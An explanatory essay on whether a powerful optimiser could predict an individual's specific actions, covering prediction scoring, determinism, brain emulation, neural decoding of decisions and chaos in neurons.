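# Can a powerful optimiser predict what one person will do?

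## What counts as predicting one person's specific action

Predicting a person's behaviour means stating in advance what that particular person will do. Everyone does this informally, and institutions do it on a large scale. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, mention doctors forecasting the course of an illness, banks forecasting whether a borrower will repay, and judges forecasting whether a defendant will appear at trial. Such forecasts often fail, and one old view attributes this to the forecaster's limitations. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that nothing would be uncertain to an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse all that data. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, applied the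 same idea to a machine with unlimited cognitive ability but bound by the laws of physics. They thought it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour would stay unpredictable even to that machine.

A neighbour might be able to predict that a woman will leave home between 8:00 and 8:15 tomorrow, but hardly anyone would try to predict the exact sentence she will be saying at 3:20 in the afternoon on 14 March next year.

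Both are specific predictions because each identifies one person, one action and a time window narrow enough for the prediction to fail clearly. They differ in their horizon, the time between the prediction and the action, which is under a day for the departure and months for the sentence. They differ even more in their base rate, which is how often the action occurs among comparable people or occasions, ignoring details of the particular case. A predictor shows skill only by beating a baseline, a simple rule such as "the same as last time" or "what most people do".

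The predictor in question is a powerful optimiser. An optimiser is anything that searches among possibilities and steers towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. People, AI systems and natural selection are all examples. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring an optimiser's strength by how small a target it hits. To do this, one counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the number of possible outcomes, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction to get a figure in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example in which reaching the second best of eight outcomes takes 2 bits. This measures how well a process steers, not how well it predicts. A thermostat, for example, holds a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather. But an optimiser whose results depend on people will usually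 do better if it knows what they are about to do.

### How specific a prediction is

Bits also measure how specific a prediction is. One bit distinguishes between two equally likely options. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* uses the example of guessing the next syllable, which takes 1 bit if there are two possible syllables and 2 bits if there are four. The specificity of a prediction is minus log2 of its base rate. If the woman has left between 8:00 and 8:15 on six working days in ten, a prediction that she will do so has a base rate of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.74 bits. A prediction of something she does on one day in 200 has a specificity of 7.6 bits.

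The figure depends on the comparison group. Among all adults in her city, the 15-minute window might include one in ten, and the same prediction would then provide 3.3 bits of information. Not everyone keeps such regular hours, either. The Federal Highway Administration's *Measuring Day-to-Day Variability in Travel Behavior Using GPS Data* checked how often people's first departure from home fell within 20 per cent of their usual clock time, counted in minutes from midnight. For someone who usually leaves at 8:00, this gives a generous window of 6:24 to 9:36. Of 24 people followed for five weekdays, two left within their window every day and ten more did so on four of the five days. The sample is tiny and not limited to commuters, but it suggests that the prediction is easy only for some people.

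We can also roughly estimate the probability of the sentence, starting with the chance that she is talking at all. *Are women really not more talkative than men* (2025) pooled 631,030 audio recordings of 2,197 people, and the Houston Herald gives its average for women as 13,349 words a day. At 150 words a minute, that is about an hour and a half of speech in a 16-hour day, so the chance that an average woman is speaking at a random waking moment is about 0.09, or 3.4 bits. Individuals vary enormously around that average.

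If the action is saying something, the prediction may also have to include the exact words. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that each character of printed English carries about 1 bit of information, an estimate that goes back to Claude Shannon's guessing games and that language models have since confirmed. A ten-word sentence has about 55 characters, including spaces, so it carries about 55 bits, which corresponds to a 1 in 36 quadrillion chance of predicting it exactly. This estimate is for print rather than speech, and stock phrases such as "see you tomorrow" carry far less information than average. It also assumes that the predictor has just read everything that came before, which makes the next words easier to predict. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that text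 keeps getting easier to predict as the model sees more of it, up to around 10,000 characters. A predictor working months before the conversation doesn't have that context.

Current tests of language models that imitate people use much easier tasks. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), the model receives the whole dialogue up to the person's turn and produces eight candidates for that turn. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) tells its judge to rate how a simulated user behaves and ignore what the user is working on. These are reasonable things to test, but a good result on either would not mean that the March sentence could be predicted.

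### Joined details

Exact sentences are hard to predict because every part has to be right. The same is true of any detailed forecast of a person's morning, such as her coat, the minute she leaves, her route, her seat on the bus and the first person she greets. Suppose the predictor has a 0.9 probability of getting each detail right, and the details are independent. The chance of getting ten details all right is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. For a hundred details, it is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. To have an even chance of getting all hundred right, the predictor would need a probability of about 0.993 on each.

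Real details are rarely independent. Rain may determine whether she wears a coat, carries an umbrella and takes the bus. If ten predictions each had a 0.9 probability of being right, and were always right or wrong together, the probability that all ten were right would also be 0.9. A good predictor uses such links by forecasting the rain. A predictor that handles questions one at a time can make errors by ignoring them. If she will visit exactly one of two friends on Sunday, and nothing shows which, 0.5 is a sensible answer for each friend. Multiplying those answers as though they were independent gives a probability of 0.25 that she visits both, which is impossible.

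### Scoring a predictor

One correct prediction proves little, because it could be a lucky guess. With many predictions, we can check calibration. When a well-calibrated predictor gives an action a 70 per cent chance, the person takes it about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because someone who gives the base rate every day is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the particular day.

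The logarithmic score, which *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) traces to work by the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, also rewards knowledge. It is minus log2 of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. A predictor that gives an action a probability of 0.9 scores 0.15 bits if the action occurs and 3.3 bits if it does not. The score is strictly proper, which means that the predictor minimises its expected score only by stating its real belief. If its real belief is 0.7, it scores 0.88 bits on average by stating 0.7 and 1.10 bits by stating 0.9. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that a predictor that claims complete certainty and is wrong receives an infinite penalty.

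A score means little without a baseline for comparison. For the action that she performs on one day in 200, always predicting "no" is right 99.5 per cent of the time, and forecasting the base rate gives an average loss of only 0.045 bits a day. For the 8:00 departure, forecasting the base rate gives an average loss of 0.97 bits. The rare action therefore looks better predicted, although both forecasts only repeat the base rate. If a predictor raises its forecast of the rare action to 0.5 on certain days, its loss is 6.6 bits below the baseline's each time the action follows and about 1 bit above it each time the action doesn't follow. Raising the forecast improves the score if the action follows more than about one time in eight. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) similarly splits the expected score into the uncertainty already present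 in the base rate, the information that the forecast adds, and a penalty for poor calibration. Once the predictor has used all the information in its data, only new information improves the score.

### Three causes of failure

Missing information is the most familiar reason for a wrong prediction. Hundreds of researchers used data from a long-running American study to forecast outcomes including teenagers' school grades. They had 12,942 survey features collected up to age 9 and were forecasting six years ahead. Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families. One boy, whom they call Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 and reported 1.75. He attended school online, and during the term those grades covered he had moved from the family dining room to the basement, where he played video games. When his mother found out, she ended the arrangement and his grades recovered.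 The survey could not have recorded the move, which happened after the last questions, but a predictor with a live view of the house would have detected it.

A predictor can also have the facts but too little computation to use them. Even a perfect forecast of tomorrow is useless if it takes a week to produce. Too little computation can also keep a predictor from finding the pattern in its data. Lundberg and colleagues call this learning error, which is the gap between what an algorithm predicts for people with identical data and the true average outcome of those people. More intelligence helps most with these problems, except where a process is computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can get its result much faster than by working through its steps.

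Finally, everything the predictor could measure may still leave the outcome open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes a woman who steps outside, notices the light of Sirius and decides to stay out a little longer. A month earlier that light was still outside the solar system, and since nothing travels faster than light, no instrument here could have registered it. The example poses little practical difficulty, because Sirius also shone last month and anyone would expect to see it tonight. The first flash of a supernova would be a better example. Some quantum events may also have outcomes that no earlier fact settles. Whether events that small ever change what a person does depends on how much the brain amplifies tiny differences.

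The three failures look alike from the outside. Researchers often call the remaining error "irreducible", but they mean different things by it. Lundberg and colleagues use the word for the spread of outcomes among people who look identical in the available data, which better data would shrink. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, reserve it for randomness that would remain after perfect measurement and perfect modelling. They argue that nobody can tell how much error is irreducible in this sense until every other source of error has been removed, so a claim that something is unpredictable is always relative to a particular body of information, even if it doesn't say so. Past failures therefore don't justify confident pessimism, because they reflect what the forecasters lacked, and a stronger predictor might have it. Optimism isn't justified either, since the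 irreducible error hasn't been measured and could be large.

### Why determinism is not enough

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. If it is true, the present already settles the woman's sentence in March, but that doesn't mean anyone can find out what the sentence is. Unlike Laplace's intellect, a real predictor is inside the world it is predicting. Its instruments have limited precision, and it would have to model the hardware it runs on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, work in the 19th and 20th centuries showed that no intelligence embedded in a world like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's whole future. Even predicting a small part of the world for a limited time may be beyond any finite predictor.

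Logic also limits prediction. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves limits on every physical device that predicts, whatever the laws of physics are. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) applies this kind of result to Laplace, concluding that even a deterministic universe could not contain an intellect that reliably predicted its future. The argument makes the predictor's own answer part of the question. If the predictor is asked "Will you answer no?", both "yes" and "no" are false. The result does not depend on chaos or quantum mechanics, and it holds even for a predictor with unlimited computing power. It rules out a predictor that is right about everything, but not a correct forecast about a person who never hears of it.

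Predictability does not imply determinism either. Even if the laws of nature involved real chance, 10,000 tosses of a fair coin would almost certainly give between 4,800 and 5,200 heads, and most people would still be asleep at four in the morning.

### Full simulation and shortcuts

One way to predict a person, suggested by Laplace's picture, is full simulation, which computes the step-by-step evolution of a detailed copy of the brain, body and surroundings. Yudkowsky remarks in *Measuring Optimization Power* that a sufficiently powerful mind might treat a human brain this way, like moving parts in a machine, without needing to think about what the person wants. A shortcut prediction uses far less information or computation. In an example from *Belief in Intelligence*, a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute, and we can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without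 picturing every turn. The neighbour who foresees the woman's 8:00 departure also takes a shortcut, using her habits rather than a model of her neurons. Because such shortcuts exist, the difficulty of full simulation does not settle what a predictor can achieve.

How well a shortcut works depends on the action, how far ahead the prediction looks and how much detail it must give. Yan and Rahal note that a person's vote is easier to predict for the next election than for one two elections later, and that predicting whether someone will have a child is a different problem from predicting when. Short-range predictions are easier partly because actions leave traces before they happen. *Enabling Delayed-Full Charging Through Transformer-Based Real-Time-to-Departure Modeling for EV Battery Longevity* (2025) searches the previous two hours of phone data, including steps, calls, screen unlocking,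 light and sound, for signs that a driver is about to leave. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) found that the reported accuracy of location forecasts depends heavily on how researchers put the question. A predictor can do well at forecasting where a woman will be in the next quarter of an hour by answering "where she is now", but that answer gets no credit if the question is where she will go next.

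## Copying or reading the person's brain

To run a full simulation of the woman who leaves home at 8:00, the predictor would have to measure the state of her brain, know how that state changes over time, supply the copy with whatever she is about to see, hear and feel, and run the copy faster than real time. Neuroscientists are working on much of this for other purposes, under the name of whole brain emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model an emulation only if it produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes. They use "simulation" for models that need only match the outputs, so a full simulation in the sense used here would be an emulation in their terms. They give the example of a language model that has learned from someone's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood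 memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

### Measuring the brain

To map a brain's wiring, researchers fix it chemically, remove it, cut it into slices that are often tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The method works only on a dead brain, so predicting a living person by full simulation would require a scanner that nobody has built.

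Functional MRI and EEG can monitor a living person's whole brain, but they can't pick out individual neurons. Implanted electrodes and fluorescence microscopes can, though in a large brain they record only a small fraction of the cells. Zanichelli and colleagues found no method that had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and they expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future.

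Mapping the wiring of a human brain would alone require enormous amounts of data and money. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a whole roundworm would fill 4 to 12 terabytes. Images of a mouse brain would fill about an exabyte (a million terabytes), and those of a human brain 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8 billion terabytes). Recent compression methods shrink such data by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce the human total to roughly 16 to 22 exabytes. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and the true cost would probably be higher because human neurons are much larger than a larva's.

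### From a scan to a running copy

A connectome leaves out much of what determines how neurons behave, such as the types of receptor at each synapse. In an experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in a worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often took different routes from those the anatomy suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. One researcher featured by MIT's McGovern Institute concludes that a simulation also needs the chemical signature of each connection and images of the whole animal's activity while it behaves.

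Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks directly on recordings from 284 worms, without using a map of their wiring. The models could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The worm has 300 neurons and the best-studied nervous system of any animal, but the models predicted only its neural activity, not its behaviour.

The table gives the position in late 2025, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it.

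| Animal | Neurons recorded at once | Wiring map | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About half | Complete, for several individuals | Crawl and respond to simple stimuli in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Tens of thousands | Complete for the adult brain | Predict circuit responses in feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | About 80 per cent of the brain | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | Reproduce some eye movements and responses to moving scenes |
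| Mouse | About a million, or 1 per cent | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain | Imitate pieces of cortex |
| Human | Very small areas, in patients | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007 per cent of the brain | Run networks of near-human size with simplified neurons and no individual's wiring |

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation "likely a few decades away". AI has already made tracing neurons much cheaper and could shorten that wait, but even a faster tracing program would only work on a brain that has been sliced.

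Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, using models that treat each neuron as either a single point or five connected compartments. The whole mouse brain then needs about 10^14 operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single top AI chip of 2025 could do the arithmetic, but it had only 288 gigabytes of memory. Scaled to the 86 billion neurons of a human brain, the same figures give roughly 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 operations per second and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which is the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 such chips. The largest AI data centres have far more chips than that, although the chips would also have to exchange signals quickly enough. More detailed models need more computing power. Simulating processes inside cells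 in microsecond steps takes a thousand times as many steps as working in milliseconds, even before adding variables.

The copy also has to get ahead of the person. Suppose the predictor needs a time P to turn its scan into a working copy, which then runs at k times real time. A forecast for a moment H after the scan is ready after P + H/k, so it is in time only if P is less than H and k is greater than H/(H − P). If the predictor scans the woman on 1 December to learn what she will say on 14 March, H is 103 days. If building the copy takes 90 of them, the copy must run at about eight times real time. If building it takes 103 days or more, no speed is enough. To predict tomorrow's departure, the predictor has only one night to do all of this.

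### Supplying the inputs

Even a perfect copy of the woman's brain, running on perfect rules, would not be enough to predict her sentence on 14 March. She will probably say it in a conversation, and her words will depend on what the other person has just said. If the copy hears a different question, it will give a different answer, which will match what she would have said to that question but not what she actually says.

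A copy of the person's brain needs simulated surroundings that respond to what it does. A list of inputs prepared in advance won't work, because a person's actions change what happens to them next. If the copy turns left where the person would have turned right, the rest of the list no longer matches what the copy would encounter. The copy also needs a body, since hunger, hormones and tiredness affect the brain.

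Other people are the hardest part of those surroundings. To predict what a friend will ask her, the predictor may need a copy of the friend, whose question may depend on what a colleague said that morning. If each person talks to ten people a day and none of the circles overlap, three rounds of conversation involve 1,110 other people. Real circles overlap, but three months allows many more than three rounds. In a deterministic world, her brain and everything that can reach her before she speaks together determine the sentence.

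Better brain scans would not remove this uncertainty. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) considers the possibility that random molecular motion averages out at some intermediate scale, such as the firing of neurons. The inside of the brain would then be fairly predictable, and the important uncertainty would come from outside. If the motion does not average out, small differences inside the brain may also grow, and the predictor would face uncertainty from both sources.

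The predictor can run the copy many times with different plausible inputs. If the copy leaves home between 8:00 and 8:15 in 930 of 1,000 runs, a sensible forecast is a probability of 0.93. This works well for actions the person would take despite ordinary changes in the weather, the news and other people's moods. For the March sentence, the thousand runs would probably produce close to a thousand different sentences. The method also multiplies the computation needed by the number of runs.

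### Quantum states that cannot be copied

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that physics might rule out the brain scan such a prediction would need. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* describes a talk in which Aaronson imagined a game where a computer tries to predict a player's choices using a model based on a scan of their brain. The scan can't be perfect because no device can copy an unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem).

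The proof starts with two quantum states whose overlap is x, where x is 1 if they are identical and 0 if a measurement can always tell them apart. If a device could copy both, there would be two of each, and the overlap between the pairs would be x². But quantum mechanics keeps overlaps constant as states evolve, so x must equal x², which is true only if x is 0 or 1. The device therefore can't copy both states if they partly overlap. Measuring the state first doesn't help, because a measurement generally disturbs the state and reveals only part of the information needed to rebuild it.

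Aaronson is interested in a stronger kind of unpredictability than ordinary quantum randomness, one in which even the probabilities are unknown. He calls it Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the exact probability that it will decay within an hour, and a predictor could give similar odds for a person's choices if they depended only on randomness of this ordinary kind. Aaronson suggests that some quantum states affecting the brain might go back to the initial conditions of the universe without leaving any record along the way that a predictor could consult. If neurons amplified such states enough to change a decision, a predictor could not even give the right odds. Aaronson presents this as speculation, and whether the brain works like this is a question for experiment.

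Aaronson also explains why a shortcut might not replace the scan. A person can base a choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an odd or even number of letters. To predict every such choice reliably, a predictor would need access to every such memory, and Aaronson thinks it would have to contain something close to a second copy of the person. This is a good argument against predicting all of someone's choices, but it has less force for the choices people usually make, such as when to leave for work, because those rarely depend on such obscure details.

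The main reply is that behaviour may depend only on coarser features of the brain. Copying a program from one computer to another doesn't require copying the quantum state of each electron, since the program depends only on which bits are 0 and which are 1. Aaronson accepts that the answer depends on whether brains have a similar layer, one that carries everything relevant to thought and that the quantum level affects only as ordinary random noise. Nobody has found such a layer, but the brain seems to store memories and habits in something fairly robust. People wake from general anaesthesia with both intact, although the microscopic state of their brains has changed completely. If the mind is mostly classical, the computer could predict most decisions, as Scientific American points out.

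Gidney (2016), a computer scientist, adds that even if the brain used uncopyable information, that information might not stay hidden. It has to interact with the rest of the brain to affect behaviour, and each interaction could give an observer a little more evidence about it. The observer might eventually reconstruct the state. This would fail if new unknown states kept arriving, for instance through entanglement with systems outside the observer's reach. The no-cloning theorem alone therefore does not show that a person is unpredictable. For that, unknown states must also keep arriving and must affect what the person does. They would be most likely to affect a choice that is almost evenly balanced.

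### Decoding a decision shortly before the act

A predictor that can't copy a brain may still be able to find signs of a decision in it. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues asked people in an MRI scanner to watch a stream of letters and press a button with their left or right index finger whenever they felt the urge. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. The researchers scanned 14 people and analysed the data from 12. They had chosen people who used both hands about equally, so guessing the hand would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

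A pattern-recognition program learned to distinguish brain activity before left presses from activity before right presses. Using signals from the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, it could predict which hand the person would use 7 seconds before they reported deciding, with under 60 per cent accuracy. The real lead may have been up to 10 seconds, because the scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind neural activity. Even a calibrated predictor with 60 per cent accuracy would have an average logarithmic score of 0.97 bits on this task, compared with 1 bit for guessing. When Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner, accuracy reached 57 per cent and the earliest predictive signals came about 7.5 seconds before the reported decision. Koenig-Robert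 and Pearson (2019), in *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement*, report a lead of 11 seconds for predicting which of two images a person would choose to picture.

Electrodes inside the brain give much better accuracy over a much shorter horizon. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, studied 12 epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. The patients watched a clock hand go round, pressed a key whenever they wanted to, and reported where the hand had been when they first felt the urge. On average they placed the urge about 0.2 seconds before the press. The researchers recorded 1,019 neurons and trained a program to distinguish the activity just before the urge from activity a second or two earlier, where guessing would be right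 half the time. With 256 neurons from the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, the program was more than 80 per cent accurate 0.7 seconds before the reported urge. With 512 neurons from across the medial frontal lobe, it was nearly 90 per cent accurate 0.5 seconds before the urge.

No single patient supplied that many neurons, so Fried and colleagues pooled recordings from different people as if from one brain. In one session with 37 neurons recorded together, accuracy at 0.5 seconds was 73 per cent. The program's estimates of when the urge would come had a standard deviation of 0.37 seconds, which is large compared with the lead time. Most of these results concern when someone will move, whereas Soon and colleagues mainly predicted which hand the person would use. The philosophical paper *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* (2019) stresses this difference,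 because a brain signal could help bring on a decision without determining which option the person picks.

In both experiments, the researchers analysed the recordings afterwards, when they already knew when each person had moved. In 2016 Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tried to predict movements as they happened, in a study that *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes as a duel between a person and a computer. Ten people wearing EEG caps won a point if they pressed a floor button with one foot while a light was green, and lost a point if they pressed after it turned red. At first the computer turned the light red at random times to set a chance level, and people won about two trials in three. It then turned the light red when it detected a coming movement in the EEG, and people won only about one trial in three. In roughly 20 per cent of trials they pressed too late, and in about 15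 per cent they began to move but stopped themselves. In the remaining trials the light turned red and the person did not move. Some of these were probably false alarms, but other signs of movement preparation in the EEG suggest that some were decisions cancelled early.

Most of the computer's predictions came at around the time the muscles became active, though some came more than 0.2 seconds earlier. People who saw the red light more than about 0.2 seconds before their muscles became active could cancel the movement without visibly starting it. Those who saw it later began to move anyway, though they sometimes stopped before pressing the button. So for most of the period in which the EEG gives any warning, the person can still cancel the movement.

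The signal that the computer was looking for is the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that can begin more than a second before a voluntary movement. Many people have taken it as a sign that the brain has already decided. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, develops a different explanation, in which much of the build-up is background activity drifting up and down at random. In the basic version of this model, activity x changes in each small time step Δt by

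(I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a weak, steady push towards moving, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, c is the strength of the noise, and ξ is a new random number at each step. The person moves when x crosses a threshold. If researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them, they will see a steady rise, because x must have been climbing shortly before it crossed. They will not see the times when x climbed and then fell back without reaching the threshold, because no movement followed.

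The review *Free Will and Neuroscience* (2016) describes a test of this idea. While people waited to move at a time of their choosing, they sometimes heard a click and had to respond at once. Their fastest responses tended to follow a similar build-up, though they could not have known the click was coming. If Schurger is right, a rising signal makes a movement more likely but doesn't show that the person has decided to move. A live predictor would then raise many false alarms, however good its electrodes were. Schurger also studied a version in which the noise changes slowly, as real neural noise does. Slow noise should help a predictor somewhat, because the present level carries more information about the next second.

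Newer experiments have studied more complex choices and more of the brain, but have not predicted choices much further ahead. In *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons* (2025), people chose between an immediate reward and a delayed one while researchers recorded 193 neurons. Before the decision, 96 per cent of the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, 75 per cent in the amygdala and 68 per cent in the hippocampus carried information about the choice. These figures are the shares of neurons that helped to predict the choice, not accuracy rates.

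Researchers can make much broader recordings in mice. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) found that, in the last 0.1 seconds before a mouse moved, 4 per cent of neurons tracked whether it would turn a wheel left or right, after allowing for what it had seen. In *Heterogeneous Medial Prefrontal Cortex Ensembles Exhibit Reproducible Internal Temporal Dynamics* (2026), activity in the prefrontal cortex predicted left and right choices above chance before the mouse acted, but activity in a sensory area did not. The timing of an action can be predicted earlier. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* (Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found predictive activity several seconds before mice moved. In the left-or-right tasks, the experimenters had fixed the options in advance and the decoder only had to pick one, so it could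 not predict any other action, such as a person in a scanner sneezing or asking to be let out.

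## How small errors grow

However good a brain scanner is, its measurements will contain small errors. If those errors stay small, a prediction based on the scan can remain accurate for a long time, but in a chaotic system they grow exponentially, even if nothing in the system is random.

To see how fast this happens, imagine two copies of a system that start in almost the same state. While the difference between them is small, it follows the formula

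error(t) = initial error × e^(λt)

where t is the time and λ (lambda) is the growth rate, or Lyapunov exponent. *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states* explains how to estimate λ in a computer model of the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. The researchers ran the model for 20 seconds, ran it again with a tiny disturbance just before the halfway point, and measured how quickly the two runs moved apart. If λ is positive, the copies diverge and the system is chaotic. If λ is negative, they converge, like two pendulums that friction brings to rest at the same point. If λ is zero, the gap stays about the same.

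The formula also gives the horizon of a prediction. Suppose the prediction is useful until the error reaches some tolerated size. Setting error(T) equal to that size and solving for T gives

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error, a better measurement adds time to the horizon instead of multiplying it. Halving the initial error adds ln(2)/λ, the time the error takes to double. Each halving requires one more bit of precision, so researchers often express the growth rate in seconds per bit. A measurement a million times more precise has about 20 more bits, since 2^20 is roughly a million, so it extends the horizon by about 20 doubling times.

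Weather forecasting has the same problem. Heninger and Johnson say that beyond about 10 days, simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather less accurately than historical averages for the same place. Forecasts for the next few days have improved roughly linearly. They suspect this improvement required exponential growth in computing power.

The formula stops applying once the error is large. Two forecasts of tomorrow's temperature might differ by ten degrees, but not by a thousand. Errors in a small, fast part of a system can therefore grow as large as they can get without ruining a forecast of something bigger. Forecasters can predict a storm's path days ahead, even though nobody can predict the gusts in a street a minute ahead.

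### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works through a simple example. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, and a ball bounces between them without losing speed. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm.

Suppose the ball's path is a tiny distance db to one side of where the predictor thinks it is. Because the disk is round, the ball hits it at a slightly different point, where the surface faces in a slightly different direction. If θ is the angle between the point of impact and the point where a head-on ball would hit, the path is a distance b = R sin θ from the line through the disk's centre. A shift of db therefore changes the angle by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The ball leaves at the same angle to the surface as it arrived, so its new direction changes by twice as much, 2dθ.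 By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, the sideways error is at least

2L × dθ = 2L × db/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) × db

With these disks, 2L/R is 5, so every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, grows to at least 5^12 × 10^-10 metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. This is more than a disk's radius, so the predictor can no longer predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

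A camera that locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre allows a forecast of about three bounces before the error reaches 2 cm. Atomic precision is a million times better and adds ln(10^6)/ln(5), or 8.6 bounces, for a total of about 12.

Heninger treats the width of an atom as a fundamental limit on precision because, under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing an object's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. This limit seems too strict for an object as heavy as a steel ball of about 80 grams, for which the principle would allow a precision of around 10^-17 metres. That would extend the forecast to about 22 bounces. But even atomic precision is optimistic for a real table, because the edges of the disks are also made of atoms, which vibrate. The conclusion hardly depends on which limit is right, since ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces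 to the forecast.

A quantum calculation wouldn't predict the ball's path any better. Heninger explains that the ball's wave function, which gives the probability of finding it in each place, spreads at the same rate as the ordinary error. A bounce or two after the limit, the ball could be almost anywhere on the table.

### Chaos in neurons and brains

Whether a nervous system behaves like the pinball table depends on which part researchers study and what that part is doing. The smallest parts are noisy. Korn and Faure (2003), in *Is there chaos in the brain?*, report that ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms into and out of a neuron, open and close with the statistics of a random process. This noise supplies small errors that chaos could amplify, but it isn't itself chaos.

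Single neurons can be chaotic. In experiments, the squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre, showed steady, periodic and chaotic firing, although AI Impacts notes that some of the stimulation was far from natural. Limited and noisy recordings make chaos hard to prove directly, so *Probing the Dynamics of Identified Neurons with a Data-Driven Modeling Approach* used a model of one lobster neuron. The model was chaotic over a wide range of input currents, but not when a strong current suppressed its activity, and apparently not in a narrow band around zero current.

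One of the clearest cases in a mammal comes from the inferior olive, a part of the brainstem that sends signals to the cerebellum. Makarenko and Llinás recorded slow voltage waves from its neurons in slices of guinea pig brain. According to AI Impacts, errors in the state of these neurons double every 5 to 10 milliseconds. At that rate, a measurement a million times more precise would extend a forecast by only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. How chaotic the cells are depends on how strongly they influence one another. In the model in *Electrical coupling controls dimensionality and chaotic firing of inferior olive neurons*, chaos was greatest at intermediate strengths, because strong connections synchronised the cells and weak ones let each cell keep its own rhythm.

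In larger groups of neurons, a change in input can start or stop the chaos. Crevier and Meister flashed a light at salamander retinas. At low rates the retina responded to every flash in the same way. Above 9 flashes a second it responded to every other flash, and above 12 it responded to at most one in four. Above 15 its responses seemed chaotic, and above 30 they became regular again. According to AI Impacts, a rabbit's smell centre normally fires chaotically but switches to a regular rhythm when the animal smells something it has learned to recognise.

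The cortex is the part of the brain that matters most for decisions. From recordings in the area of a rat's cortex that handles touch from the whiskers, London, Roth and colleagues estimated in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010) that one extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 more in the neurons it connects to. If each of those caused another 28, there would be more than 600,000 after four steps. This growth can't last, because the extra spikes also excite inhibitory neurons, which quieten others. Total activity may soon return to normal, but different neurons will have fired at different times. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how fast neurons fire, because the exact timing of their spikes is too noisy.

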